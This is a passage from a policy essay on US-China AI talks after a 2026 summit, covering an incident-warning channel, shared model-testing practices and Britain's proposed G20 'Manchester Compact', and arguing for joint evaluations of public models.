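The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have agreed on very little. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

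On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The two governments plan to exchange best practices for testing such models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Sharing these practices falls far short of relying on each other's test results, and neither government has announced a plan to certify testing tools.

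Britain is trying to reach a wider group through the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia and whose presidency Britain holds in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

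The compact is only a proposal. It concerns checks on developers and does not specify whose software the independent experts would use or who would vouch for it. Britain also has no dedicated AI law to build on, because the government wants international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

Of the five arrangements, only the first and the last could begin on a small scale within talks like these. American and Chinese experts could each run their own tool on the same public model, exchange full reports and try to explain any differences, as Singapore, Britain and the United States did in 2024. No secrets would be at risk, because anyone can download the model. If they could not settle a difference on a public model with all the logs shared, they would have little hope of settling one on a secret model.
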